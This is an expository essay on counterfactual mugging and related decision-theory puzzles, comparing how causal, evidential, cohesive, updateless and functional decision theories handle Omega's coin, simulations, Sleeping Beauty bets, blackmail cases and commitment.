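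Nesov's coin is deterministic, so there is no other branch in which somebody gets the $10,000. An agent that cares only about the actual world therefore places no value on that money. Anthony DiGiovanni writes in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) that the world in which the coin landed the other way "simply doesn't exist". He adds in the comments that he doesn't care about such worlds "when the real world has its own problems to fix".

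One Less Wrong contributor has suggested describing the updateless agent as caring only about the actual world, and only about whether its present act there scores highest on a certain fixed function. An agent like this doesn't care about unreal worlds, but it wants a high score rather than money. On either description, the agent in Nesov's story would need a new desire before it had a reason to pay, much like the causalist that pays because it would be ashamed to refuse.

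Concern for other worlds is even harder to make sense of when the coin is logical. To make it difficult to appeal to other branches, Carlsmith has Omega use a digit of pi, with a price of $1,000 and a prize of $1,000,000. If the digit is odd, there is no possible world in which it is even, and *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* calls preferences about impossible worlds nonsensical.

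### Perhaps the agent is Omega's simulation

When the coin lands heads, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done on tails. It could do this by running a detailed simulation in which the agent sees tails and hears the request. The simulated agent must not be able to tell that it is simulated, or it might behave differently from the real one. An agent who sees tails and hears the request therefore can't tell whether it is real or simulated.

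Suppose Omega runs one simulation if the coin lands heads and none if it lands tails. Exactly one agent hears the request in either case, so an agent that hears it should think it is equally likely to be simulated or real. If it is simulated, the coin landed heads, and paying causes Omega to give the real agent $10,000. If it is real, paying costs $100. CDT therefore values paying at 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. A causalist that reasons this way pays because of the effects of its act, which is how it makes every other decision.

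This changes Nesov's story, as *Disentangling four motivations for acting in accordance with UDT* notes. Omega is supposed to be honest, but here it tells the simulated agent that the coin landed tails when it landed heads. The agent also no longer faces a certain loss, so the argument doesn't show that anyone should accept one.

For a causalist to pay, it must also suspect that it is in a simulation that Omega relies on. Suppose Omega predicts by some other method, while the agent's friend Bill, who has no influence on Omega, runs a simulation of the request whenever the coin lands heads. Paying inside Bill's simulation achieves nothing. A causalist that thinks it is equally likely to be real or one of Bill's simulations values paying at 0.5 × $0 − 0.5 × $100 = −$50, so it refuses.

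The calculation gives the same result if the simulated agent does influence Omega but cares only about itself. Carlsmith makes this objection about Newcomb's problem. Omega will shut the simulation down as soon as the simulated agent has chosen, so a selfish one gets nothing whatever it chooses. One might answer that the simulated agent ought to care about the real one, since they share a past and a personality. Carlsmith replies that this criticises the agent's values, which decision theorists normally take as given. Omega could even predict how an agent that wants paperclips would choose by simulating one that reasons the same way but wants staplers, and neither would have any reason to help the other.

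Suppose an agent thinks it is equally likely to be simulated or real, and would, if simulated, value the real agent's dollars at a fraction *w* of its own. Paying is then worth 0.5 × *w* × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, which is positive if *w* is above 1 per cent. The threshold is the same for an agent that cares about the world that didn't happen, but the simulated agent's concern is easier to understand because the person it would be helping exists.

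Omega may not need a simulation. Carlsmith suggests that it could predict from the agent's genes or by watching many similar people. With Nesov's numbers, Omega need only be right a little more than half the time, and crude statistics might be enough. An agent that knows Omega works this way can't reasonably suspect that it is a simulation in the ordinary sense. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a bolder answer. Perhaps an agent should think it might be anything that is sure to act as it does, including a prediction in Omega's mind.

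### How many simulations?

A Less Wrong commenter found a case in which counting simulations leads an agent to pay when it shouldn't. On tails, Omega asks for $101. On heads, it runs two simulations of the agent and offers a prize of $100. Before the toss, being a payer is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $101 = −$0.50, so it is better not to be one. But an agent that hears the request might reason that two of the three agents who could be hearing it are simulated. It would then value paying at 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33, and pay. Over many games, it would lose an average of 50 cents a game.

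The mistake is to credit each simulation with the whole $100, when the two together bring the real agent only $100. Suppose Omega picks one of the two at random and bases the prize on what it does. Each simulation then has an even chance of determining whether the real agent gets the prize, so paying in one of them is worth $50 to the real agent. The corrected expected value of paying is 2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $101 = −$0.33, so the agent refuses.

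The same method works for other ways of predicting. Count one "hearing" each time an agent, real or simulated, hears the request:

| How Omega predicts | Expected hearings | CDT's value for paying | Advantage of paying before the toss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One simulation, on heads only | 1 | $4,950 | $4,950 |
| One simulation, however the coin lands | 1.5 | $3,300 | $4,950 |
| On heads, an even chance of one simulation or a random guess | 0.75 | $3,267 | $2,450 |
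| Price $101, prize $100, two simulations on heads, one picked at random | 1.5 | −$0.33 | −$0.50 |

In every row, CDT's value for paying is the advantage before the toss divided by the expected number of hearings. That number is positive, so the value and the advantage have the same sign, and in these cases a causalist pays exactly when paying is the better policy before the toss.

This depends on how the agent assigns credence. The table uses *generalised thirding*, which makes the probability of being in a given situation proportional to the expected number of agents in it. The name comes from the Sleeping Beauty puzzle, in which experimenters wake a woman once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she doesn't remember any earlier waking. "Thirders" think that on waking she should give heads a probability of one third, while "halfers" think it should stay at one half because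 she was going to wake up either way.

Halfing doesn't combine well with CDT. In the second row, a halfer gives heads a probability of one half and splits the other half equally between being real on tails and being simulated on tails. If Omega asked for $150 and offered $100, a thirder who follows CDT would refuse, but a halfer who follows CDT would value paying at 0.5 × $100 − 0.25 × $150 = $12.50 and would pay, even though payers lose $25 on average.

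### How far this reconciles CDT with the best policy

Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein proved in 1997 that the ex ante best policy is always compatible with CDT and generalised thirding if everything that depends on the agent's policy is an exact copy of the agent. Cooper and colleagues extend this to looser kinds of dependence. In their model, an agent chooses a policy that may be random, such as paying with probability *p*. Other parts of the world, called dependants, act with probabilities that are functions of *p*. Omega's prediction is a simple example, since a perfect Omega that runs one simulation on heads predicts payment with probability *p*.

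Cooper and colleagues count a policy as compatible with CDT if an agent that expects to follow it would never expect to gain by acting differently on a single occasion. Their main theorem is that, given suitable self-locating beliefs (beliefs about which of the possible decision-makers one is), a policy passes this test if and only if no small shift towards any act would raise its ex ante expected utility at the margin. A policy with the highest ex ante expected utility therefore always passes. The theorem requires the dependence to be differentiable, so that a small change in the agent's policy has a roughly proportional effect on the dependants.

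In Omega's usual deal, a policy of paying with probability *p* has an expected value of *p* × $4,950 before the toss. This value increases with *p*, so the only optimal policy is to pay with certainty.

The theorem does not require literal simulations. If the dependence on the agent's policy is a suitable kind of polynomial, the agent can model each dependant as running a fixed number of simulations of the agent and combining the results. For other differentiable cases, Cooper and colleagues propose a rule called *generalised generalised thirding*. It gives the agent more credence in being a particular dependant if that dependant responds more strongly to the agent's policy. These weights replace the numbers of simulations.

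However, policies that are not the best can also pass the test. In the deal with a price of $101 and two simulations, suppose that Omega gives the $100 prize only if both simulations pay. An agent that expects always to pay now reasons that, if it is simulated, the other simulation will pay, so its own choice decides the whole prize. It values paying at 2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33, and this time it has made no mistake about its influence. Paying with probability *p* is worth $50*p*² − $50.50*p* before the toss, and three policies pass:

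| Probability of paying | Expected value before the toss |
|---|---|
| 0 | $0 |
| 0.505 | −$12.75 |
| 1 | −$0.50 |

Never paying is the best policy and passes, as the theorem guarantees. But always paying also passes, and so does paying about half the time, which is the worst policy. Cooper and colleagues report the same pattern in a prisoner's dilemma between twins, one of whom chooses twice without remembering the first time. CDT with their beliefs endorses cooperating with probability 0.88, which is best, but also never cooperating, and cooperating with probability 0.36, which is worst. So a causalist can use the theorem to defend the best policy, but the theorem doesn't show that a causalist will find it.

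The paper also proves that no adjustment of beliefs will work for every problem. If the dependence can jump abruptly, there are problems in which CDT can't endorse the best policy under any theory of self-locating belief that meets two modest conditions. First, the theory must give some credence to being any exact copy of the agent that might exist, and treat the agent's act as making that copy more likely to act the same way. Second, it must give no credence to situations that have no chance of arising. The positive results also assume that, once the policies are fixed, each choice is random and independent of the others. Those results wouldn't cover an Omega that rewarded only agents who were certain to pay, because its response would jump between certainty and the slightest chance of refusing.

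DiGiovanni objects to choosing beliefs because of the acts they support. He points out that nobody is certain which decision theory is right, and that it would be bizarre to change one's beliefs about the world whenever one's confidence in CDT changed. Some defenders of generalised thirding never mention Omega, so a causalist can adopt it without facing this objection. The more elaborate weights are harder to defend in this way, because Cooper and colleagues are openly looking for beliefs that justify good policies.

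### Choosing a payoff known to be lower

Suppose the agent is sure that it is real and that the coin landed tails, and it cares only about actual money. Under MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs, it should refuse to pay, because it knows the payoff of each act. Carlsmith finds the principle attractive but doesn't think it decisive.

He starts from Parfit's hitchhiker. You are stranded in the desert without cash and will die unless you reach the city. A selfish driver, who is extremely good at predicting people, will take you there only if he predicts that you will then withdraw $10,000 and give it to him. Once you are in the city, he can't make you pay. Under both CDT and EDT, you should keep the money, so people who follow either theory rarely get a lift.

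Carlsmith would be happy to pay. While still in the desert, he would also be willing to strap on a bomb that would blow off his arm if he didn't pay. He asks why, in that case, he shouldn't just pay without the bomb. He admits that gratitude and respect for promises may affect our reaction, and suggests replacing the driver with a mean, unconscious machine that wants you to burn the money and destroys itself before you reach the cash machine.

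Paying looks more reasonable in the hitchhiker's case than in Omega's, though. A hitchhiker who reaches the city and pays has already been rescued, and would probably have died in the desert as a refuser. An agent that pays Omega on tails has received nothing, and would be $100 better off as a refuser. The two cases are alike from before the prediction, but a person can accept that the hitchhiker should pay, because every hitchhiker who pays is better off as a payer, without accepting that the agent should pay Omega.

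Carlsmith's other argument is addressed to people who take one box in Newcomb's problem. The best argument for taking both boxes is that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would tell you to take both, whatever it contained. If you knew what the friend knows, Guaranteed Payoffs would apply and would also require taking both. One-boxers already reject advice they know a better-informed friend would give, so Carlsmith thinks they should hesitate before calling it absurd to accept a known loss. An evidentialist can answer that taking one box is evidence of a million only until you know what the box contains. The argument gives causalists no reason to pay, because they take both boxes anyway.

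Comparing theories across many cases gives another reason to judge by policies. In a case called XOR blackmail, termites in your house would cost you $1,000,000. An accurate predictor finds out whether you have them, and she sends you a letter asking for $1,000 if exactly one of two things is true: you have termites, or she predicts that you will pay on receiving the letter. An evidentialist who gets the letter pays, because people who pay after getting it don't have termites and people who refuse do.

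Paying doesn't protect the house, since payers and refusers have termites equally often. If one house in a hundred has termites, a payer gets the letter whenever the house is sound, and so spends an average of $990 each time the predictor does this. A refuser gets the letter only when there are termites, and spends nothing. Before any letter arrives, even an evidentialist would want to be committed to refusing. Choosing the policy that was best beforehand means refusing here and paying Omega, and Carlsmith counts the good result in the blackmail case in favour of choosing this way. DiGiovanni is willing to accept EDT's advice to pay even in this case. He notes that once you hold a letter from a perfect predictor, you can't both refuse and have no termites, and that following EDT never prevented you from committing yourself beforehand.

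Carlsmith suspects that much of the dispute about paying is about words. People who would refuse to pay can agree that it is wise to commit in advance, so the remaining question is whether to call the payment itself rational. He doubts that there are objective facts about what is rational, so he doesn't find that question deep.

But an agent facing Omega still has to choose whether to pay, and the choice can be agonising when more is at stake. In another of Carlsmith's examples, you have a button that will destroy the world. Aliens want to conquer the world intact, and would have stayed away if they had predicted that you would press the button when they invaded. They predicted that you wouldn't, and the invasion has begun. A policy of pressing would have been best beforehand, but pressing now would kill everyone, and it is too late to deter the invasion. Carlsmith points out that leaders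 with nuclear weapons face choices of this kind. His argument removes an objection to paying, but it doesn't show that an agent should always do what it would have committed itself to. He is also very unsure which earlier standpoint an agent following that rule should judge from.

### The case for updating anyway

DiGiovanni defends an evidentialist that updates on everything it learns, even where this leads to a certain loss. His example, adapted from the philosopher Rachael Briggs, adds two bets to the story of Sleeping Beauty. She can take the first on Sunday, before the experiment, and the second each time she wakes. With small margins filled in, the bets are:

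| | Coin lands heads (one waking) | Coin lands tails (two wakings) |
|---|---|---|
| Sunday's bet | +$15.20 | −$14.90 |
| Waking bet, each time | −$19.90 | +$5.10 |
| Total if she takes every bet | −$4.70 | −$4.70 |

On Sunday the first bet is worth 15 cents on average, so she takes it. If she is a thirder, she gives tails a probability of two thirds when she wakes. As an evidentialist, she also expects to make the same choice both times she wakes, so she counts the $5.10 twice. The second bet is then worth 2/3 × $10.20 − 1/3 × $19.90, or about 17 cents, so she takes that too and loses $4.70 in total however the coin lands.

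She counts the tails world twice, once because it contains more wakings and again because her choice is evidence about what she does in all of them. An evidentialist that gives each possible hearer equal credence double-counts in the same way in the $101 deal, because it treats its own payment as evidence that both simulations pay. The calculation that values paying at $33 follows from that agent's theory.

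DiGiovanni distinguishes two situations. If someone offers Beauty the chance to commit herself on Sunday, she has nothing to update on yet, and under EDT she should commit to taking only the first bet. If nobody does, she will wake up believing that tails is more likely and that the second bet is favourable. Taking both bets guarantees a loss, but when she wakes she can no longer choose the two together. Under EDT, an agent should take the best act available to it, and plans it could have made earlier are no longer available. He compares this with the view that an agent should pay in counterfactual mugging if it had an opportunity to commit itself, and should refuse if it was "born into" the problem, as the agent Nesov describes was.

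A commenter under the post found it strange that updating should be correct if hardly anyone would do it. The commenter argued that agents that can change themselves will want to stop updating, so most agents that ever exist may descend from agents that stopped. DiGiovanni replied that those descendants don't update because their predecessors committed them to this, and that no predecessor had done so for him.

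The commenter then asked why it should matter that you never made a commitment. Suppose you resolve today to act on the probabilities you hold today if you ever become convinced that updating is a mistake. If that happens, you might realize that you would have made the same resolution at fifteen if you had known about the problem, and that only an accident of history prevented it. Why not act as though you had made it at fifteen? DiGiovanni answered that updating would be a mistake only from the point of view of a hypothetical predecessor choosing between plans, and "that's just not my perspective."

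He allows that someone might take it as a basic principle that decisions should be best from the ex ante standpoint, and says he can't call that person wrong. But a loss like Beauty's counts against updating only for someone who already accepts that principle or a similar one, such as a requirement that a person's choices be consistent over time.

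## How does an agent choose a policy before it observes?

Anyone who hears of Omega's deal before the toss can see that paying on tails is the better policy. Following that policy is harder once the coin has landed tails and refusing looks better by $100. Some proposals change only the agent's circumstances, while others replace its reasoning.

### Contracts and self-modification

The contract changes only the cost of refusing, by adding a $1,000 penalty, so the agent pays the $100 to avoid a larger loss. Any penalty above $100 would work if a court would enforce it. Since the agent never has to pay the penalty, it could pay a lawyer any fee below $4,950 to draft the contract and still expect to gain.

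A contract covers only the deals its author thought of, but an agent that can rewrite its own decision procedure, as a computer program might, can prepare for many deals at once by becoming an agent that pays in all of them. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) ask how much this helps an agent that starts with CDT. They worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of advanced AI, and wanted to know whether designers could rely on a machine with a flawed decision theory to repair itself.

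In one test case, someone is about to copy an agent and make the two copies play a prisoner's dilemma against each other. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the agent can rewrite itself before the copying, causal decision theory (CDT) favours becoming a cooperator, because the copy will inherit the change and each will get 2. If its first chance comes after the copying, CDT favours making no change, because each copy regards the other's behaviour as beyond its influence. Both then defect and get 1. The agent has the same goals at both times, but its later choice can affect only one of the copies.

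Soares and Fallenstein conclude that, at any time *t*, CDT recommends becoming an agent that always does whatever would have had the best causal effects, as judged from *t*. This rule, called Son of CDT, does well against predictors who study the agent after *t* but badly against those who studied it earlier. Similarly, a causalist wouldn't sign the contract after Omega's prediction, because signing could then only cost it $100 on tails. Both the rule and the contract require the agent to prepare before it sees the coin, which the agent in Nesov's story can't do.

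### Keeping to a plan

Perhaps an agent can simply decide on Monday to pay and then do so, without a penalty or a rewritten procedure. Philosophers call this being *resolute*. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* examines whether a rational agent can stick to a plan that conflicts with the preferences that go with its current perspective. Meacham mentions Edward McClennen, David Gauthier and Michael Bratman as philosophers with views of this kind. Unlike an agent that has bound itself, a resolute agent could still refuse on tails, but it treats its earlier plan as a reason to pay.

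Andreou discusses two arguments that this is rational. The first is that it can be rational not to reconsider, because people who reopened every settled question would waste time and give in to temptation more often. On tails, the agent might therefore hand over the money without thinking about it again. That seems a weak reason to pay Omega, because working out that refusing saves $100 takes a second, and the agent isn't tired, tempted or confused.

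The other argument is that we should evaluate ways of deliberating instead of acts, and that it is rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when this goes against one's preferences at the time. This fits Omega's deal better, since an agent that deliberates by making plans and keeping them expects $4,950. The argument is close to Gauthier's view that an act is rational if it results from a good disposition, so its defenders must answer Parfit's examples of good dispositions that lead to pointless harm.

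Even if one of these arguments succeeds, it applies only to an agent that has made a plan, and the agent in Nesov's story hasn't.

### Cohesive decision theory

Meacham's own rule, to do whatever you would have wanted to bind yourself to do, removes the need for a plan. He calls it *cohesive decision theory*. The rule ranks comprehensive strategies, each of which assigns an act to every decision problem, by what he calls their cohesive expected utility:

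CoEU(*S*) = Σᵢ *ic*(*wᵢ* : *S*) × *iu*(*wᵢ*)

Here *S* is a strategy, and the sum is over all possible worlds *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on. The function *iu* gives the agent's initial utility for each world, and *ic*(*wᵢ* : *S*) is the agent's initial probability for *wᵢ* on the supposition that it follows *S*. The agent finds the strategy with the highest total and takes the action that strategy specifies for its present situation. In the evidential version, *ic*(*wᵢ* : *S*) is an ordinary conditional probability, while in the causal version it is the probability *wᵢ* would have if one made *S* true and changed only what that would cause.

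To apply the evidential version to Omega, suppose that the agent initially gave a tiny probability *d* to ever facing this deal. Compare two strategies that differ only in whether the agent pays on tails. The strategy of paying is better by *d* × $4,950. If *d* is one in a billion, the advantage is about half a thousandth of a cent, but it is still an advantage, so the agent pays. (This assumes that its initial beliefs don't give comparable weight to some other being that punishes payers.)

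The agent can do the calculation on Tuesday, after Omega has asked for the money, even if it has never thought about Omega before. Meacham stresses that the rule requires no willpower, plans, foresight or earlier commitment. An agent that follows it doesn't have to resist a wish to maximise expected utility by its current probabilities, because that was never its rule for choosing.

The agent still uses what it has learned. Meacham counts the agent's current probabilities as part of the decision problem, so seeing tails changes which instruction in the strategy applies. The initial probabilities determine only which strategy is best.

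An agent might not remember what it initially believed. Meacham therefore gives a second formula, which uses only what the agent believes and values now:

CoEU₂(*S*) = Σᵢ *cr*(*icᵢ*) Σⱼ *icᵢ*(*wⱼ* : *S*) × *u*(*wⱼ*)

The agent evaluates the strategy under each set of initial probabilities *icᵢ* that it might have had, using its current utilities *u*, and weights each result by *cr*(*icᵢ*), its current confidence that it started with that set. Suppose it is 10 per cent sure that it began by thinking Omega's coin was fair, and 90 per cent sure that it began certain of tails. Given that Omega makes the offer, paying is then worth 0.1 × $4,950 − 0.9 × $100 = $405, so the agent still pays.

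Under the causal version, the agent pays in fewer cases. If this version selects the strategy that the agent would have bound itself to at the start of its life, the agent pays when Omega makes its prediction during the agent's lifetime. The agent refuses if Omega predicted before the agent existed, because no commitment the agent could have made would have affected that prediction.

Meacham acknowledges that his rule has awkward results. It recommends that the alcoholic go to the bar, because going and staying sober is the best strategy, even though she expects to drink once there. When Satan offers Eve the infinitely divided apple, the rule permits her to stop after finitely many pieces but doesn't require it. The views of McClennen, Gauthier and Bratman require her to stop if she had planned to.

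### Updateless decision theory

Wei Dai reached a similar position from a different direction. In his 2009 proposal, *updateless decision theory* (UDT), the agent thinks of itself as a program that receives an observation and returns an act, and thinks of the world as one or more larger programs in which its own program may run in several places. Leaving out the technicalities, it chooses as follows:

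1. Start with a list of possible world programs and a fixed weight for each.
2. Receive an observation *x*.
3. For each available act *a*, suppose that one's own program returns *a* when given *x*, and work out what then happens in every world program, including wherever someone else computes or predicts what one's program returns.
4. Add up the utilities of the results, using the weights from step 1.
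5. Return the act with the highest total.

An updating agent would revise the weights between steps 2 and 3, but a UDT agent keeps them the same and treats the observation only as the input for which it must choose an output.

In Omega's case, the agent gives equal weight to two world programs, one in which the coin lands heads and one in which it lands tails. The observation *x* is Omega saying that the coin landed tails and asking for $100. If the agent's program returns "pay" when given *x*, the agent loses $100 in the tails program. In the heads program, Omega asks for nothing, computes that the agent would return "pay" if given *x*, and gives it $10,000. The average is $4,950, against $0 for "refuse", so the agent pays. The timing of Omega's prediction doesn't matter, because a program returns the same output for a given input no matter when someone computes it, even before the agent's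 birth.

Dai soon found a flaw in this version and described it in 2010, in *Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy*. In Dai's example, Omega has copied you and numbered the copies 1 and 2. Each copy learns its number and must choose option A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise they get nothing.

The copy that sees "1" has to work out what the program would return for "2" if it returned A for "1". A and B both look worthless if it assumes that the copies will choose alike, and both look worth $10 if it assumes that they will choose differently. Either way the options tie, and the copy that sees "2" finds the same tie. If the program breaks ties by taking the first option on the list, both copies choose A and get nothing.

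Dai's remedy was to choose a whole policy at once. Here there are four:

| Act on seeing "1" | Act on seeing "2" | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |
| B | B | $0 |

The program picks one of the two middle rows, and each copy looks up the act for its own number. The two middle rows also tie, but both copies search the same list in the same way, so they pick the same row. The revision changes nothing for Omega's coin, because only one of the coin's two outcomes gives the agent a choice.

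Choosing whole policies can take an enormous amount of computation. With *m* acts and *n* possible observations there are *m*ⁿ policies, since the agent can combine any act after one observation with any act after another. Suppose an agent gets answers to 20 yes-or-no questions and then chooses between two acts. There are about a million possible sequences of answers, and the number of policies has 315,653 digits.

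In most problems the agent can avoid this search. If what it does after one observation affects its payoff only in the cases where it makes that observation, as the proof of Good's theorem assumes, it can find the best policy by choosing the best act for each observation separately. For the 20 questions, that means evaluating about two million combinations of an observation and an act. An updating agent does even less, because it waits to see which answers it gets and finds the best act for only those. In ordinary cases, then, an agent can carry out the best policy with little computation by updating.

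### Blackmail and policy selection

Soares and Fallenstein call Dai's revised method *policy selection*, and they illustrate it with a case in which the best policy is to refuse to pay. The agent is an AI system that has grown rich on the stock market. A researcher who can predict it perfectly from its source code has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the agent can stop it only by sending $100 million. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only if she is quite sure that the agent will pay. They call this case *counterfactual blackmail*.

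| Policy if the virus appears | Result once the virus is out | Result judged beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | −$100 million | −$100 million, because the researcher releases it |
| Refuse | −$150 million | $0, because she doesn't |

Once the virus is out, CDT favours paying, so the researcher, who foresees this, releases it. An agent that selects its policy before observing anything chooses to refuse, so the researcher never releases the virus.

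Here the agent benefits from its policy in the actual world. A payer in Omega's game loses $100 half the time, whereas an agent that would refuse a perfect blackmailer never bears the cost of refusing. The cases become more alike if the researcher can make mistakes. Suppose she always identifies payers but sometimes mistakes a refuser for one. Refusing is the better policy as long as she makes this mistake less than two thirds of the time, since 2/3 × $150 million is $100 million. But a refuser that sees the virus loses $50 million more than it would have by paying. Schwarz's complaint about the blackmailer who wanted $1 then applies, because the agent can no longer avoid the blackmail.

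Soares and Fallenstein also give a general argument for policy selection. An agent that chooses policies can always imitate an updating agent, because "after each observation, do what updating recommends" is one of the policies it can choose. The reverse isn't always possible, so a policy chooser never does worse and sometimes does better. This is right if one measures success by the probabilities the agent held before observing, but a person who refuses to pay Omega on tails already rejects that measure.

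Policy selection alone doesn't remove every weakness of CDT. In a variation called *retro blackmail*, the researcher works from a stolen copy of the agent's original source code. After the theft, but before she decides whether to release the virus, the agent can rewrite itself so that it will never pay. A CDT agent reasons that her prediction depends on what the stolen copy would do, which it can no longer affect. If the copy would rewrite itself, she won't release the virus whatever the agent does. If the copy wouldn't, she will release it, and the agent will do better if it can still pay. So the agent declines the change. If it is sure that the copy would decline too, it would even spend $49 million to stop somebody else from making the change, because a version that can't pay would lose $150 million instead of $100 million.

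Choosing whole policies by their causal effects leads to the same result, because the agent still cannot influence the stolen copy. Soares and Fallenstein therefore treat UDT as a combination of two ideas. The first is to choose policies instead of acts. The second is to evaluate a choice as the output of a program, which determines what every copy of that program does. An agent that accepts both refuses to pay the retro blackmailer. If Omega read the agent's code on the day the agent left the factory, the agent needs both ideas to pay on tails.

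To make the second idea precise, Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that searches for mathematical proofs. It lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. For each outcome in turn, it goes through the policies and looks for a proof that if its own program returns that policy, the world program produces that outcome. It adopts the first policy for which it finds a proof. Suppose the world program for Omega's deal returns the average of the heads and tails payoffs. The best outcome is then $4,950. The world program runs the agent's program to make Omega's prediction, so the algorithm can prove that paying leads to $4,950, and it pays.

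This algorithm is a definition that can't be run, because it would have to know whether a proof exists at all. It also does badly in a game devised by Vladimir Slepnev. A human and an agent that can fully simulate the human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets that many dollars. Otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the agent is a superb predictor, and so writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing. The algorithm keeps observations from harming the agent in Omega's game, but here the agent is harmed by its own deduction about what the human will write. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent.

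### Functional decision theory and impossible suppositions

The same institute's best-known version of the second idea is FDT, the theory that MacAskill criticises with his bomb case. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, presented it to academic philosophers. Yudkowsky and Soares had earlier written it as a formula:

FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = argmaxₐ E(*U* | do(FDT(*P*, *G*, *x*) = *a*))

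The agent has probabilities *P*, an observation *x*, and a graph *G* that shows which facts depend on which others, including facts about what programs return. "Argmax" picks the act *a* with the highest value, and "do" means setting one item in the graph directly and updating everything that depends on it. FDT appears on both sides because the agent sets the output of its own procedure.

This formula selects an act for one observation, as the first version of UDT does. *FDT and the sacrificial volunteer's dilemma* (loops, 2026) cites a footnote in which Yudkowsky and Soares say they would prefer a version that selects a policy, FDT(*P*, *G*), and then looks up the act for *x*. For Omega's coin, both versions pay if the agent does not update *P* on the observation.

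In *A cat-belling problem for FDT*, Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2026) argues that the formula has no definite meaning. To use it, an agent that in fact pays has to work out what would be true if its program returned "refuse". But what a program returns for a given input is a mathematical fact, so the agent is asking what would follow if a mathematical truth were false. Taylor calls claims about what would follow in such cases *computational logical counterfactuals*. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that finding out how other facts depend on a program's outputs is a large open problem, though elsewhere in their paper they call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical". Taylor thinks the problem is not well posed, because there are no facts about this dependence to find.

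The proof-searching algorithm shows how these suppositions can go wrong. Consider a program that always returns "low", in a world where "high" would bring 3, "medium" 2 and "low" 1. One can prove that the program never returns "medium". In standard logic a false supposition implies anything, so one can also prove that if the program returned "medium", it would get 3. The algorithm may therefore identify "medium" as the program's best policy. Soares and Fallenstein note that this doesn't happen when the algorithm evaluates itself, because it would then adopt a policy it had proved it would never adopt. But the example shows that people mean something other than logical implication when they ask what would have happened.

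The objection affects some ways of choosing a policy in advance more than others. jessicata aims it at FDT's formula and expressly leaves out UDT. But Dai's procedure also requires working out what would happen if the agent's program returned a given output, so its defenders need a similar explanation. As jessicata points out, Dai himself criticised logical counterfactuals in 2019. Meacham's rule is less vulnerable because its evidential version uses only conditional probabilities, and an agent that starts out unsure which strategy it will follow can have a probability for Omega's prediction conditional on each. An agent that can bind itself before Omega predicts needs only ordinary causation.

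But conditional probabilities can mislead an agent that is nearly certain how it will act. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that will almost certainly take an inferior act, and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had damaged it. Taking the best act is then evidence of damage, so it looks bad to the agent. An agent that is nearly sure it will refuse Omega might regard paying as a sign of a fault in its circuits. If it is completely sure it will refuse, the probabilities conditional on paying are undefined.

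None of the methods has much trouble finding the value of paying in Omega's case, because the prediction is assumed to match what the agent would do. It is harder when no such connection is given. An agent may have to decide whether a program in an unfamiliar language is a copy of its own, or how much its choice bears on someone who has only a rough idea of how it thinks. jessicata objects to FDT as a complete theory of such cases, and one can accept that objection and still think an agent should pay on tails.

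### When several policies are equally good

An agent choosing a policy also has to deal with ties. In the dilemma that loops describes, each of 1,000 agents running the same deterministic procedure can pay $1 to volunteer. If anyone volunteers, everyone who didn't gets $1 million, while volunteers get nothing. Each agent cares only about its own money. If they all have the same observations, they act alike. Everyone then loses $1 if they volunteer and gets nothing if they don't, so nobody should volunteer.

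If each agent has a serial number from 1 to 1,000, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ policies, and under the best of them exactly one agent volunteers. An agent that doesn't yet know its number then has a 99.9 per cent chance of $1 million, so it expects $999,000. If agents volunteer at random instead, each expects at most about $992,000, which requires volunteering with a probability of about 0.7 per cent.

But there are 1,000 such policies, one for each number, and they are all equally good. The agents get one volunteer if they all break the tie in the same way, but they may get several or none if they don't. FDT's published form has no rule for breaking ties, so it doesn't settle whether the agents cooperate. A commenter under the post doubted whether a good decision theory should have to break ties in a fixed way when it could toss a coin.

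The agent whose number comes up is in much the same position as one that sees tails. It pays $1 because of what it would have gained with another number, and gets nothing in return. As loops points out, an agent that already knows it would be the designated volunteer doesn't want to adopt FDT, just as a causalist doesn't want to become a payer after the coin has landed tails.

Meacham suggests a rule that could cover such groups, though he doesn't discuss ties between their members. The rule ranks whole assignments, each of which gives every possible agent a comprehensive strategy. To avoid choosing whose initial beliefs to use, he supposes that one set is objectively correct. A simpler rule is enough for Omega's deal, because only one agent has to choose.

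### A theory of commitment?

Many philosophers find it absurd to call paying on tails rational. In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Schmied suggests that supporters of UDT and FDT could stop calling it that. Decision theory would be about which choices are rational, and a separate subject, commitment theory, would be about how to make one's future self depart from rational choices. The central recommendation is to make "the great commitment", Schmied's term for a resolution to do from now on whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

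A person who has made this commitment can pay Omega on tails without having heard of the deal beforehand. A contract or an ordinary plan, by contrast, has to describe the situation it is meant for. Schmied expects the views of McClennen, Gauthier and Bratman to fail in situations that nobody anticipated. HeWthinks MacAskill's proposal to apply CDT separately to acts and dispositions has a similar gap. Once the agent knows that a deterministic coin landed tails, even an evaluation of its dispositions no longer counts what would have happened on heads.

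The commitment is supposed to be psychological, a deep attachment to what one's earlier self would have wanted. Schmied compares it to telling yourself in the evening to get up early, which sometimes works. Keeping the commitment in MacAskill's example means taking the box with the bomb and burning to death, and Schmied says that whether anyone could do that is an empirical question. Paying Omega $100 is a far smaller sacrifice. But Omega rewards only people who would pay, so someone who resolves to pay but would break that resolution on tails gets nothing on heads.

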